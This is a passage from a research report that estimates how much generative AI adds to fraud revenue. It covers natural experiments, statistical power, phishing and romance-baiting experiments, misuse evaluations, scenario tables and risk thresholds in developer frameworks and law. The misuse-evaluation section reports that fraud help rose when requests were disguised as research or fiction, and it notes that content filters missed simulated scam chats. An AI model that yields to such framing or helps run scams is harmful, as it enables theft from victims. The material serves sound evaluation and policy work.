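Researchers can also estimate AI's effect by comparing types of fraud that use it to different degrees. Barracuda's figures for April 2025 show AI in 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise, a difference of 37 percentage points. If losses from spam-led frauds had grown 4% more than losses from business email compromise, going from no use of AI to using it in every case would have added about 11% to losses (4 divided by 0.37). This assumes that AI helps equally in both types of fraud, which is doubtful, since one well-written email to a finance director can make more money than a million spam messages.

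*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of text-message scams based on Reddit data, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in reply-based scams, which need the victim to write back. The rise coincided with the spread of both chatbots and cheap phishing kits. Comparing reply-based scams with click-based ones could help separate the two explanations, because kits mainly help scams that need the victim to click a link, while chatbots should help most with conversation. If chatbots were the cause, reply-based scams should have grown faster than click-based ones, and the gap should be larger for the kinds that need long conversations.

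### Bans, closures and holidays

When no single comparison group closely tracked the affected group before AI tools became available, an analyst can use the synthetic control method. This method takes a weighted average of several groups, with the weights chosen so that the average closely tracks the affected group over that earlier period. For example, a mixture of 60% bank impersonation by text and 40% card theft might track losses to voice-cloning scams. Groups unaffected by AI are hard to find, however, because ChatGPT became available in most countries on the same day.

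Access to ChatGPT did differ between countries for a few weeks in 2023. Italy banned it on 31 March over data privacy, and OpenAI disabled it for users there until late April. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the ban as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes access for some people and not others. It compared the weekly output of software developers in Italy with that of developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban.

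The same design would work less well for fraud. The ban affected only scammers located in Italy, and few of the gangs that defraud Italians are there. The ban was also shorter than many romance-baiting scams. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that other tools built on OpenAI's models, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, stayed available, so the ban shows only the effect of having ChatGPT as well as those tools.

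Users also found ways around Italy's ban on ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used a form of synthetic control to estimate how many Italians would, without the ban, have used Tor, a network that disguises a user's location. The study concludes that developers' output fell only briefly because Italians found ways to regain access. Professional fraudsters, who already disguise their location, would presumably have regained it quickly.

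Other staggered releases might allow a better comparison. A voice-cloning company may add Polish a year before Czech, and an analyst could then compare impersonation losses in Poland and the Czech Republic during that year. This works only if no rival tool offered Czech in the meantime and the company didn't choose Polish first because demand in Poland, including criminal demand, was already growing faster.

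A shock to the supply of AI tools would affect criminals more directly, but most vendors on Huione's marketplace stayed in business after it was disrupted, according to Burns Koven. Before looking for an effect on victims' losses, an analyst should therefore check whether payments to the AI vendors fell. The closure can be used to measure what AI adds only if they did, and the analyst should then compare scams that had relied on those vendors with scams that used the marketplace only for laundering.

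Another test uses the dip in romance-baiting payments during Chinese New Year, when staff are away. If chatbots, which can work through the holiday, are taking over the conversations, the dip should shrink each year, particularly for gangs with traceable AI purchases. A compound that cancelled its workers' holiday would show the same change, so the test needs a comparison with gangs that made no such purchases.

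No published study appears to have used any of these stronger designs to estimate what AI adds to fraud.

### Why a 10% effect is hard to see

In the invented country used to define uplift, AI raised fraud revenue by 11%, from 90 to 100. An increase that large would matter a great deal to banks, but a before-and-after comparison could easily miss it.

Suppose an analyst has 12 months of losses before AI and 12 months after, and that monthly losses normally vary with a standard deviation of 15% of the average. If the months are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two years is:

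15% × √(1/12 + 1/12) = 6.1%

The test has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 2.8 times the standard error, or 17%, at the usual 5% significance level. This chance, called the test's power, is only 37% for a true effect of 10%.

In practice, monthly fraud figures aren't independent, because a large gang or a successful scam script lasts longer than a month. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring months raises the standard error to about 10.6%. Fraudsters also adopt AI gradually, and if its effect climbs steadily from zero to 10% during the second year, it averages only 5% over that year.

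| Assumptions | Effect needed for 80% power | Chance of detecting a 10% effect |
|---|---|---|
| Independent months, full effect at once | 17% | 37% |
| Correlated months, full effect at once | 30% | 16% |
| Correlated months, effect builds up over the year | 59% by the year's end | 8% |

In the last row, the chance of detecting a real effect is barely above the 5% chance of a false positive. A flat series is therefore very weak evidence that AI adds nothing. The table also overstates the chance of detecting a real effect because it ignores trends. Estimating a separate trend on each side of the break, as interrupted time series analysis does, roughly doubles the standard error of the estimated jump.

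Adding more data improves precision slowly. Detecting a 10% effect with 80% power takes about three years of data both before and after AI tools became available if months are independent and there are no trends, and almost nine years on each side if months are correlated. Payment systems, defences and the AI models all change over such a long period, so a longer study has more possible causes to rule out. Using weekly instead of monthly data doesn't help much either. In Luu and Samuel's second model, the correlation between neighbouring weeks is about 0.65, so their 145 weeks contain about as much information as 31 independent ones. This is why the standard error of the jump doubled, from 155 to 328 reports.

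Low power also inflates the significant results. With a standard error of 10.6%, only estimates above about 21% are significant, so a study that detects a true effect of 10% would report at least twice that. If researchers publish only the significant results, the published effects will be too large even if every calculation is right.

Comparing two types of fraud can remove some of the noise and some of the other possible causes of a change in losses. If monthly losses to each type vary by 15% and have a correlation of 0.8, the gap between them varies by 9.5%. Below a correlation of 0.5, however, the gap is noisier than either series alone. Data from 50 banks would help more than a single national total if the banks' customers differ in their exposure to AI-assisted fraud.

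## Combining trace data with experiments to reach a range

In an experiment, the researcher decides whether participants hear from a chatbot or a person. The comparison therefore can't be distorted by large gangs choosing to use AI, or by a cryptocurrency boom, which affects both groups alike. But researchers can't ethically let participants lose their savings, so experiments stop at a click, an installed app or a pretend investment. Financial records show real payments but not what caused them. An analyst can use experiments to estimate AI's effect at one stage of a fraud, then use records to judge how much of that effect could have reached a gang's revenue.

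### A week of messages from a person and a machine

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to romance baiting. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One was a person from the first author's university with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the humans with 18%, a ratio of about 2.6. Participants also reported more trust in the AI (p = 0.007).

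With 22 participants, those percentages represent 10 and 4 people. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, an exact test gives p = 0.03. If even one of them refused the AI, p is at least 0.07. The direction of the result is believable, particularly alongside the trust scores, but the data would also fit a true ratio of 1.5 or 5. The human also recommended a different app, a puzzle, while the AI recommended a productivity tool, and some people may have preferred the productivity tool.

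Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, so it may have outperformed the human partners partly by being more attentive. A scam compound could get some of the same advantage by assigning each worker fewer victims. Real scammers also have months of practice and work under threat, and Gressel and colleagues accept that the human partners in their study probably did worse than a real gang would.

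The choice of comparison matters even more for an estimate of uplift in 2025. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said that their operation used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a gang that had handed the whole trust-building stage to AI, and insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper. The experiment compares AI alone with people alone, so it doesn't test the arrangement in the compounds, where people used AI.

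### Clicks on phishing emails

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails on 7,741 staff at a German university. AI models searched the web for each person's address and used what they found to write personalised emails. A researcher wrote another 100 personalised emails by hand from the same kind of information. Everyone else received a generic email.

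| Type of email | Share who clicked | AI-personalised rate divided by this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by a person | 24.2% | 0.4 |
| Personalised, written by AI | 10.0% | 1 |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | 2.4 |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% | 2.7 |

AI more than doubles the click rate or cuts it by more than half, depending on what the gang was sending before. Even a gang that wrote good emails by hand might gain from switching, because it could send many more. The researcher needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails, which drew 24 clicks. In that time, the AI system could have written about 930 emails on one graphics card, which would have drawn about 93 clicks at the rate it achieved.

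Part of the 2.7 ratio is a selection effect. Czybik and colleagues could personalise emails only for staff with some public information online, but most generic emails went to staff with none, who turned out to be less likely to click on generic emails. They also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information. Averaging the click rates for those people gives about 6.8% for the AI-written version and 4.9% for the human-written one, compared with 10.4% for AI-personalised emails, averaged the same way. Among similar people, personalisation therefore multiplied clicks by roughly 1.5 to 2.1. The university had warned all staff to expect phishing, which probably lowered every rate.

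In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) got far more clicks from 101 volunteers who expected marketing emails. Ordinary spam drew clicks from 12%, emails by human experts from 54%, fully automated AI emails from 54%, and AI emails that a person had checked from 56%. The AI matched the experts here, although it did much worse than a person in the German study. With about 25 people in each group, a small accident can noticeably change the click rate. A formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13.

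Both teams put the cost of an automated email at three or four cents. Heiding and colleagues also estimated that AI could make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. They found no credible estimate of the chance that a click leads to money, so they used conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9%. With those rates, the estimated profit from automated phishing ranges from $21 to $342 an hour for a phisher who could otherwise earn the world's average wage. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into a payment.

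In this calculation, AI and the human experts have the same success rate per email and earn the same $136 per success. Nearly all of AI's advantage comes from spending one minute on each email instead of 30. A gang with plenty of untried targets could use the saved time to email more of them and earn more, but a gang that has run out of targets would save only wages.

Some newer studies measure only how people rate messages, not even whether they click. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured how suspicious participants found AI-written emails. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) measured how convincing participants found messages that they knew were all simulated phishing. Such ratings can help explain why a message works, but we can't derive a revenue multiplier from them.

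### What chatbots tell a would-be fraudster

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft measured the help a criminal can get from a chatbot before meeting any victim. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) reports 20,088 evaluations of 14 language models. Each test had 12 fixed requests, two for each of six stages from planning to expansion. Another AI model graded the answers from 1 to 6 on whether a criminal could use them directly, and separately on whether they went beyond a web search.

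Answers scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic advice, 88.5% of the time for direct usefulness and 67.5% of the time for information. Only 5.6% of answers contained ready-to-use material, but the share was 22.5% for two open-weight models that developers had retrained to stop refusing. Disguising the requests as research or fiction raised the average usefulness score by 0.86 points. Mai and colleagues conclude that the information text models provide adds relatively little to fraud, unless the criminal makes a serious effort to get round the models' safeguards.

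An average over 14 models probably understates the help available, because a criminal can choose the most compliant one. The low scores reflect refusals as well as ability. The researchers relied on experts' opinions to judge whether an answer went beyond a web search, and did not measure what a person could find unaided.

These results are compatible with the AI's success in the romance-baiting experiment. A scam compound already has scripts and trainers, so it has little need for advice on how to run a scam. It needs somebody to chat pleasantly for weeks, and a request to do that contains little that would make a model refuse. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through three commercial content filters, and none of the filters correctly identified any of them. As AISI points out, its tests also left out images, audio and video, so they don't measure what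 a cloned voice or a swapped face adds.

### An experiment measured in dollars

The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), a Canadian financial regulator, ran the only one of these experiments to measure the outcome in money. More than 2,000 Canadians divided a hypothetical $10,000 among six investments on a simulated social network. Some were legitimate, some were conventional scams, and some were scams the researchers had enhanced with widely available AI tools. According to the OSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), participants put 22% more into the AI-enhanced scams than into the conventional ones.

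If real investors behaved the same way and nothing else changed, the revenue multiplier would be about 1.2. But the participants were unusually easy to defraud. A browser warning cut the share of money going into scams by 17 percentage points, which the OSC describes as a 31% reduction, so participants without the warning must have put about 55% of their money into scams. Few people would do that with their own savings. The trial also held the number of scams fixed, so it leaves out any extra revenue from reaching more people.

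### From one stage to revenue

A 2.6-fold gain at the trust-building stage raises revenue by the same factor only if every later stage keeps pace. In the compound that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of staff found victims and built trust, then passed each victim to senior staff, who took the money.

Suppose a compound starts 1,000 conversations a month, and its senior staff can handle 200 victims. If workers win the trust of 18%, the senior staff receive 180 victims. With AI they receive 460 but can still handle only 200, so they take on 11% more victims than before. Revenue may rise by more than 11%, because they can now choose the richest 200. Over a year or two the gang could train more senior staff, and the multiplier would grow.

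The extra victims may also be less profitable, because installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending money to a stranger. Suppose 18 of every 100 people would trust either a human or an AI, and half of them would eventually pay. Another 28 would trust only the AI, and a fifth of them would pay. Using AI would then raise the number of paying victims from 9 to 14.6, a factor of 1.6.

The money victims can raise also limits how much AI can add to fraud. Romance-baiting gangs usually keep asking for money until the victim stops paying or has nothing left. If a gang already takes 80% of what its victims can raise, better persuasion can increase the amount it takes per victim by at most 25%.

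Banks and governments can greatly reduce losses without changing the multiplier, m. From 2013 to 2017, officials in Western Australia wrote to people whose transfers looked like payments to scammers. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI and Retail Investing Scams and Countermeasures* (2024) reports that 73% of the recipients who had sent money stopped, and another 13% sent less. Some might have stopped anyway. If a warning stops the same share of payments with AI as without, it lowers both revenues by the same proportion and m does not change. The multiplier falls only if AI-assisted payments are easier to interrupt, perhaps because a busier gang moves more money through the same accounts.

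Gangs are also limited by how much money they can launder, though this limit looks looser than it once did. Chainalysis estimates that cryptocurrency laundering exceeded $82 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, and says that the Chinese-language networks are growing fast. An extra billion or two dollars of fraud due to AI would be small by comparison. A shortage of launderers would also reduce the gangs' profit before it reduced their revenue, since the victims have already paid.

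The romance-baiting experiment did not measure how AI affects first contact, because participants had agreed to chat every day. Most real targets presumably ignore a stranger's text. AI could help a great deal by making it cheaper to approach people. If it doubled the number of people who replied and multiplied the share of them who came to trust the scammer by 1.5, revenue could triple, provided that the gang had enough senior staff. The laboratory ratio of 2.6 is therefore not an upper limit on m either.

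Financial records can help show how AI adds to fraud. If it mainly wins over more people, gangs that adopt it should receive more first payments, like the $1,000 that Ruth sent to test the platform. If it makes each victim more trusting, later payments, like her $14,000, should grow. The ledger alone can't always show which payments came from the same victim, but exchanges' own records and detailed complaints can.

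### Scenarios for 2025

Chainalysis has traced at least $14 billion in on-chain scam revenue for 2025, PYMNTS reported. With that figure as R, the attribution formula, R × p × (1 − 1/m), gives very different amounts depending on p and m. This calculation assumes zero displacement for now.

| Scenario | p | m | Revenue AI added ($ billion) | Revenue without AI ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accounts for the whole gap between buyers of AI tools and other scams | 0.6 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
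| AI helps about as much as in the Canadian trial | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 12.6 |
| The same effect, but AI users take less of the money | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| AI cuts gangs' costs but doesn't raise their revenue | Any | 1 | 0 | 14 |

These are scenarios, not estimates, and the table gives no reason to think the middle rows more likely than the others.

The published values of p and m also use different definitions. Chainalysis's 60% covers scammers who use AI in any of several ways, while its 4.5 covers only those with visible payments to certain AI vendors. Putting both into the formula assumes that a gang with a free chatbot gains as much as one with a traceable purchase of face-swapping software. If the two figures described the same operations, about a quarter of all scam operations would have visible links to AI vendors, which Chainalysis could check in its own data. The 1.2 is based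 on a third measure, the pretend dollars that each participant invested.

Past revenue gives some reason to doubt the top row. By Chainalysis's updated count, scammers were already taking over $12 billion a year before ChatGPT, but the top row implies that without AI they would have taken only $7.5 billion in 2025. If the total grows to the $17 billion that Chainalysis expects, that figure rises to about $9 billion. Better policing or a move by gangs to bank transfers could have caused such a fall, but anyone who defends the 4.5 as an effect of AI needs to explain why other fraud would have shrunk so much.

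### Which input matters most

To see how much each input matters, an analyst can start from a central case and change one value at a time. The central case here uses invented values. It assumes coverage of 80%, so the $14 billion represents true revenue of $17.5 billion. It also sets p at 0.5 and m at 1.5, and assumes that victims would have lost 20% of the added money to other frauds anyway. AI's net addition is then $2.3 billion.

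| Input changed | Range tried | AI's net addition ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue multiplier (m) | 1 to 4.5 | 0 to 5.4 |
| AI users' share of revenue (p) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.9 to 4.2 |
| Coverage | 100% to 50% | 1.9 to 3.7 |
| Share of added money displaced from other frauds | 50% to 0% | 1.5 to 2.9 |

The high value of p takes account of the interviews, in which every insider asked about AI described daily use. The interviewees were not a random sample and worked only in compounds. The low value for coverage allows for a revision as large as the one Chainalysis made to its 2023 total for all cryptocurrency crime, although *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* attributes much of that revision to launderers and other service providers.

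The multiplier accounts for more of the estimate's range than any other input, and it would still do so if its upper value were only 2. One good measurement of what real gangs earned before and after they adopted AI would narrow the estimate much more than finding every missing scam address.

Small multipliers deserve the most attention because the share of losses attributed to AI rises more slowly as m grows. Raising m from 1.1 to 1.5 increases the amount attributed to AI by 24 cents for each dollar that AI users take, while raising it from 3 to 4.5 increases that amount by only 11 cents. A study precise enough to distinguish 1.1 from 1.5 would therefore be more useful than one that could distinguish 3 from 4.5.

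Coverage matters more if it differs between groups. In the scenario with p at 0.6 and m at 1.2, AI users received $8.4 billion of the traced money and everyone else received $5.6 billion. If Chainalysis has found only 60% of the AI users' revenue but 80% of the rest, the true figures are $14 billion and $7 billion. AI then added $2.3 billion before displacement, instead of the $1.4 billion estimated from the traced money.

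### Replacing scenarios with probabilities

The estimate ranges from zero, with every input in the sensitivity table at its lowest-uplift value, to $19.6 billion, with every input at its highest. That range is too wide to be useful, and its top requires four unlikely things to be true at once. A probability distribution solves this by weighting each combination of inputs by how likely it is.

Murray and colleagues propose a method for AI risks in which experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each input. The analyst fits a probability curve to each set of answers, then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one value from every curve, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The distribution of results shows the chance that AI added more than any given sum.

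A version small enough to do by hand uses a few values for each input. Keep coverage at 80% and displacement at 20%, which happen to cancel out and leave $14 billion to multiply. Then give p and m these invented weights:

| Input | Possible values and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| p | 0.2 (25%), 0.6 (50%), 0.9 (25%) |
| m | 1 (15%), 1.2 (40%), 2 (30%), 4.5 (15%) |

There are 12 combinations. If p and m are independent, the median addition is $1.4 billion and the average is $2.7 billion, because a few large values raise the average. There is a 15% chance that AI added nothing and a 19% chance that it added more than $5 billion.

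The answer depends heavily on the weights. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from m = 1.2 to m = 2 raises the median from $1.4 billion to $2.2 billion. An analyst who publishes a distribution should also publish the weights and the reasons for them, because readers may otherwise mistake a careful calculation for good evidence.

The assumption that p and m are independent is also doubtful. A broad definition of AI use includes gangs that only use AI to translate a few messages, so it raises p and lowers the average m. Independent draws still pair p = 0.9 with m = 4.5 almost 4% of the time, which implies that AI adds $9.8 billion. Drawing p and m together, under one definition of AI use at a time, would avoid such pairs.

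The weights should change with new evidence. Scam revenue has been steady since 2021, which is a reason to put less weight on 4.5. A larger romance-baiting experiment that compared AI with people who already use chatbots would help set the weights on values between 1 and 2.

### What a published estimate should disclose

Anyone who publishes a figure for how much AI adds to fraud should state:

- whether it measures revenue, profit or harm, and whether it subtracts money that victims would have lost to other frauds;
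- what the counterfactual removes (all generative AI or only the newest model) and whether banks' defences stay the same in it;
- the types of fraud, countries, payment methods and dates it covers, and when the analyst collected the data;
- the estimated coverage, separately for AI-linked operations and the rest;
- what evidence counts as AI use, and whether p is a share of the money or of the gangs;
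- where m comes from, how many operations are in each group, and what they earned before they adopted AI;
- for any experiment, who took part, what the AI competed against, what outcome stood in for money, and how the analyst got from that outcome to revenue;
- a range, the input that moves it most, and any inputs that depend on each other;
- who paid for the work, what they sell, and which steps an outsider can repeat.

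## Using the estimate to set risk thresholds

A developer or regulator can set a threshold on what a model can do or on the harm they expect it to add. A capability threshold for fraud might be that a model can hold a ten-minute phone call in a cloned voice without most listeners noticing. An expected-harm threshold might be that a model would add more than $100 million a year to fraud losses. Expected harm weights each outcome by its probability, so a 10% chance of $1 billion counts as $100 million.

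Developers can test a capability before release, but they can't tell from the result how much harm will follow. Two equally good voice-cloning models could add very different amounts to fraud if one company checks its customers' identities and the other lets anyone download the model. Murray and colleagues object that developers' frameworks set thresholds only for capabilities, which are the source of the risk, and not for the risk itself. American aviation regulators, by contrast, do limit the risk. They require that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

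Risk thresholds and capability thresholds can work together. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses expected harm to decide where to set a capability threshold, and leaves the decision to release a model to a fuller assessment. This approach suits fraud better than most AI risks because people lose money to fraud every day, so analysts can check a forecast against financial records.

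### Where fraud falls in the companies' frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published frameworks for severe risks. The three best-known frameworks contain no threshold for fraud itself.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one is for automated research. None covers cybercrime. The policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. Anthropic addresses other harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects.

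The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold for cyber capabilities. A model reaches it if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. A chatbot that talks a pensioner into paying a scammer does neither. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in that version and left it to other policies.

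Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 comes closest. Its cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" from high-impact cyberattacks, but gives no dollar figure. Its harmful manipulation threshold covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Romance baiting is a form of manipulation, but the harm would also have to be severe to meet this threshold.

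### Why a single-incident rule misses fraud

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. To comply with the law, Anthropic wrote a separate framework that covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage; and loss of control.

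About 55,600 losses the size of Ruth's $18,000 would add up to the legal threshold of $1 billion. Different gangs would cause them over many months, so nobody would naturally call them a single incident. The fake video meeting that cost Arup $25 million reached only a fortieth of the threshold. A few schemes pass $1 billion, as the Smart Business Corp Ponzi scheme did, and a lawyer might argue that one scheme is one incident. But a model that added $20,000 a year to the takings of each of 100,000 small operations would do $2 billion of damage a year without any single incident coming near the threshold.

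European rules may fit better. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a systemic risk, and *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) argues that this could include many small attacks that add up. The code also lists harmful manipulation, which describes an investment scam better than "sophisticated cyber-attack" does.

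### A baseline of $500 billion

A regulator who wants to limit AI's addition to 10%, or to $10 billion, needs to know how much crime there is already. A March 2026 report by Lukosiute and colleagues, published by the research organisation GovAI, compares 27 estimates for cybercrime as a whole, which range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. The largest, equal to about 22% of the world's output, came from a RAND model that applied the losses from unusually serious incidents to entire industries.

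Lukosiute and colleagues estimate the cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their estimate is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Amount | Source | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' direct losses | $200 billion | A 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults | The six crimes in the survey make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals, and losses rise in proportion to national income |
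| Businesses' losses and clean-up costs | $200 billion | A British government survey of 2,180 businesses | A year's incidents cost three times as much as the worst one, and public bodies suffer in proportion to their size |
| Spending on defence | $100 billion | Market researchers' figures for security spending | Half of the $200 billion total goes on prevention and half on dealing with incidents |

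The estimate for businesses depends heavily on judgement. In the British survey, 43% of businesses had a breach or attack, 16% of those suffered a bad outcome, and their worst such incident cost £8,260 on average. That averages about $726 for every business in the country. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by 3 to cover the year's other incidents, by 1.4 million businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to extend the estimate from Britain to the world. They get about $176 billion, which they round to $200 billion. They call the factor of 3 a subjective judgement. If the worst incident were the only costly one, the total for businesses would be about $59 billion.

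The figure for individuals is no more reliable. Bank and card fraud accounts for 78% of the average loss in the American survey, but only about 1% of respondents reported losing money to it. The scaling is also inconsistent. The table of inputs lists the six crimes' share of all cybercrime against individuals as 14% in 2024, but the formula uses 30%. With 14%, individuals' losses would be about $440 billion and the overall total about $740 billion.

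The $500 billion is too broad a measure of fraud because it includes hacking, repairs and security software, and most of that money never reaches a fraudster. It also omits stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations and lost trust. The $200 billion for individuals comes closer, but the survey behind it predates chatbots and most of the growth in cryptocurrency investment scams.

Lukosiute and colleagues also made a rough estimate for scam compounds. Multiplying 370,000 forced workers by a reported quota of $25,000 a month gives $111 billion a year, which is probably too high because workers often miss their quotas. The prices that gangs charge to release or sell a worker suggest $35 billion at most. Lukosiute and colleagues suspect that the true figure is between the two. TRM Labs' figure for all cryptocurrency fraud in 2025 is at the bottom of that range.

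The uncertain baseline matters most when a threshold is in dollars. OpenAI's framework describes severe harm as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI and SB 53 both use $1 billion. The table shows how much AI would have to increase cybercrime to add a given dollar amount of harm.

| Added harm | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
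| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |

A rise of 0.2% is too small to detect with any available statistic. Yet AI may well have added more than $1 billion to fraud already, since the invented weights in the previous section gave a median addition of $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency scams alone. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that such totals are too uncertain to show AI's effect.

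### From attempts to expected harm

Forecasting models avoid the problem of detection by building up the harm from its parts. Anterola and colleagues multiply the yearly number of attempts (N) by the chance that each succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). They calculate this with and without AI for each type of attack, and add up the differences:

Added harm = N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀

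One of their ten types is business email compromise and similar deception. Without AI, they assume 2 million attempts a year, a 17% success rate and $250,000 per success, for a total of $85 billion. They get the 17% by multiplying a 70% chance of getting access, a 60% chance of then carrying out the deception and a 40% chance of then turning it into money. In their estimate, AI adds 300,000 attempts, of which 20% succeed, resulting in 60,000 more successes and another $15 billion.

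The model's estimate for public access to a system as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview is $67.9 billion a year across all ten types. The four low-skill types, which include phishing and email compromise, account for $49.65 billion of that.

Nearly all the inputs are assumptions. Anterola and colleagues chose the ten baseline figures to add up to GovAI's $500 billion, and they say that the dominance of low-skill crime is a modelling choice. Some of the values already look doubtful when compared with existing records. The FBI's average loss to business email compromise is about $123,000. The model's category is somewhat wider, but replacing the model's $250,000 with $123,000 would cut the baseline from $85 billion to $42 billion and AI's addition from $15 billion to $7.4 billion.

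By contrast, applying the 20% success rate only to the extra attempts lowers the estimate. If AI also raised the success rate of the 2 million existing attempts from 17% to 20%, it would add $30 billion instead of $15 billion.

The model also multiplies the amount AI adds to fraud by a factor for how people can access the AI. The factor is 1 for public access and 2 for open weights, so open weights raises the $15 billion for email compromise to $30 billion. For the same fraud, a public service with safety filters has a factor of 0.58, which gives $8.7 billion, and a service limited to approved customers has a factor of 0.005, which gives $75 million. Anterola and colleagues have no measurements to support these factors and describe them as targets for an audit.

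For fraud, this model's greatest weakness is that it measures capability with a simulated attack on a company network. The result doesn't affect the figures for phishing and email compromise, so a system that never completed the attack would still add about $49.9 billion. A developer therefore can't use the model to tell whether a new release is more dangerous than the last one when used for fraud.

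SaferAI's nine cyber risk models, one of which covers phishing and email compromise by amateurs, have a similar gap. To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks of 40 tasks each: Cybench, which has hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. An estimator considers the hardest task an AI system can solve, then judges how such a system would change each factor in the risk, from the number of attackers to the damage per attack. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates into a distribution of yearly harm.

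Nine human experts did this for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other scenarios, language models stood in for the experts, and their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers tended to be lower than people's. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (manipulating people), so the phishing estimates assume that skill at hacking puzzles is some indication of skill at deception. They also assume that criminals get round every safeguard.

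Anterola and colleagues report that the best AI systems now solve about 93% of Cybench, which leaves it little room to measure further improvement. With scores this high, analysts can start to compare predictions of harm with what criminals actually took. SaferAI's models, for example, predicted considerably more harm once AI could solve every task in its benchmarks.

### Calibrating a forecast with fraud records

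Suppose a regulator wants to forecast how much a new generation of AI models will add to investment scams in one country. The regulator could use fraud records to improve the forecast in four steps.

The baseline is last year's losses. Bank returns and complaints, corrected for under-reporting, show that 20,000 victims lost an average of $50,000, or $1 billion in all. The records don't show how many people the scammers approached, but the forecast needs only the ratio of attempts with the new models to attempts without them.

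Last year's losses already include the effect of older AI tools, so they are a suitable baseline for forecasting what the new models add. To estimate the effect of all generative AI, the regulator would first have to subtract the losses those older tools added. Anterola and colleagues treat GovAI's $500 billion estimate as a baseline without AI, although much of the data behind it comes from 2024 and 2025.

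**Measured multipliers can replace assumed ones.** Suppose experts guess that the new models will let a gang approach 50% more people with the same success rate, multiplying its revenue by 1.5. They expect the gangs that adopt the models to account for half of the $1 billion baseline revenue. The forecast is then $500 million × 1.5 + $500 million = $1.25 billion, a rise of 25%. A tracing company then compares gangs' revenue before and after they adopted the previous generation of models, using a suitable comparison group, and finds a multiplier of 1.2. With that multiplier, the forecast falls to $1.1 billion, a rise of 10%. The measured multiplier is a better starting point than a guess, though it may not hold for the new models.

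The regulator publishes its forecast before the year begins and later compares it with actual losses. It expects other causes to raise fraud by 5%, so the full forecast is $1.155 billion, from 23,100 victims losing an average of $50,000 each. Losses turn out to be $1.24 billion, from 22,900 victims losing an average of about $54,100 each. The forecast number of victims was almost right, and the error came from the average loss.

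**Revising the part that was wrong.** If the average loss also rose by 8% among victims of gangs that don't use AI, the likely cause is something general, such as a rising stock market, and the regulator should change its forecast for the other causes. If it rose only among victims of gangs that use AI, the multiplier was too low. The regulator should make the same comparison even when the total matches the forecast, because two errors can cancel out.

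Murray and colleagues see the ability to check predictions against results as a main advantage of putting numbers on risk. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and yearly figures show no such rise, its makers know they have to review it. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase fraud can't be checked in the same way.

### A 10% threshold in a year when losses rise 26%

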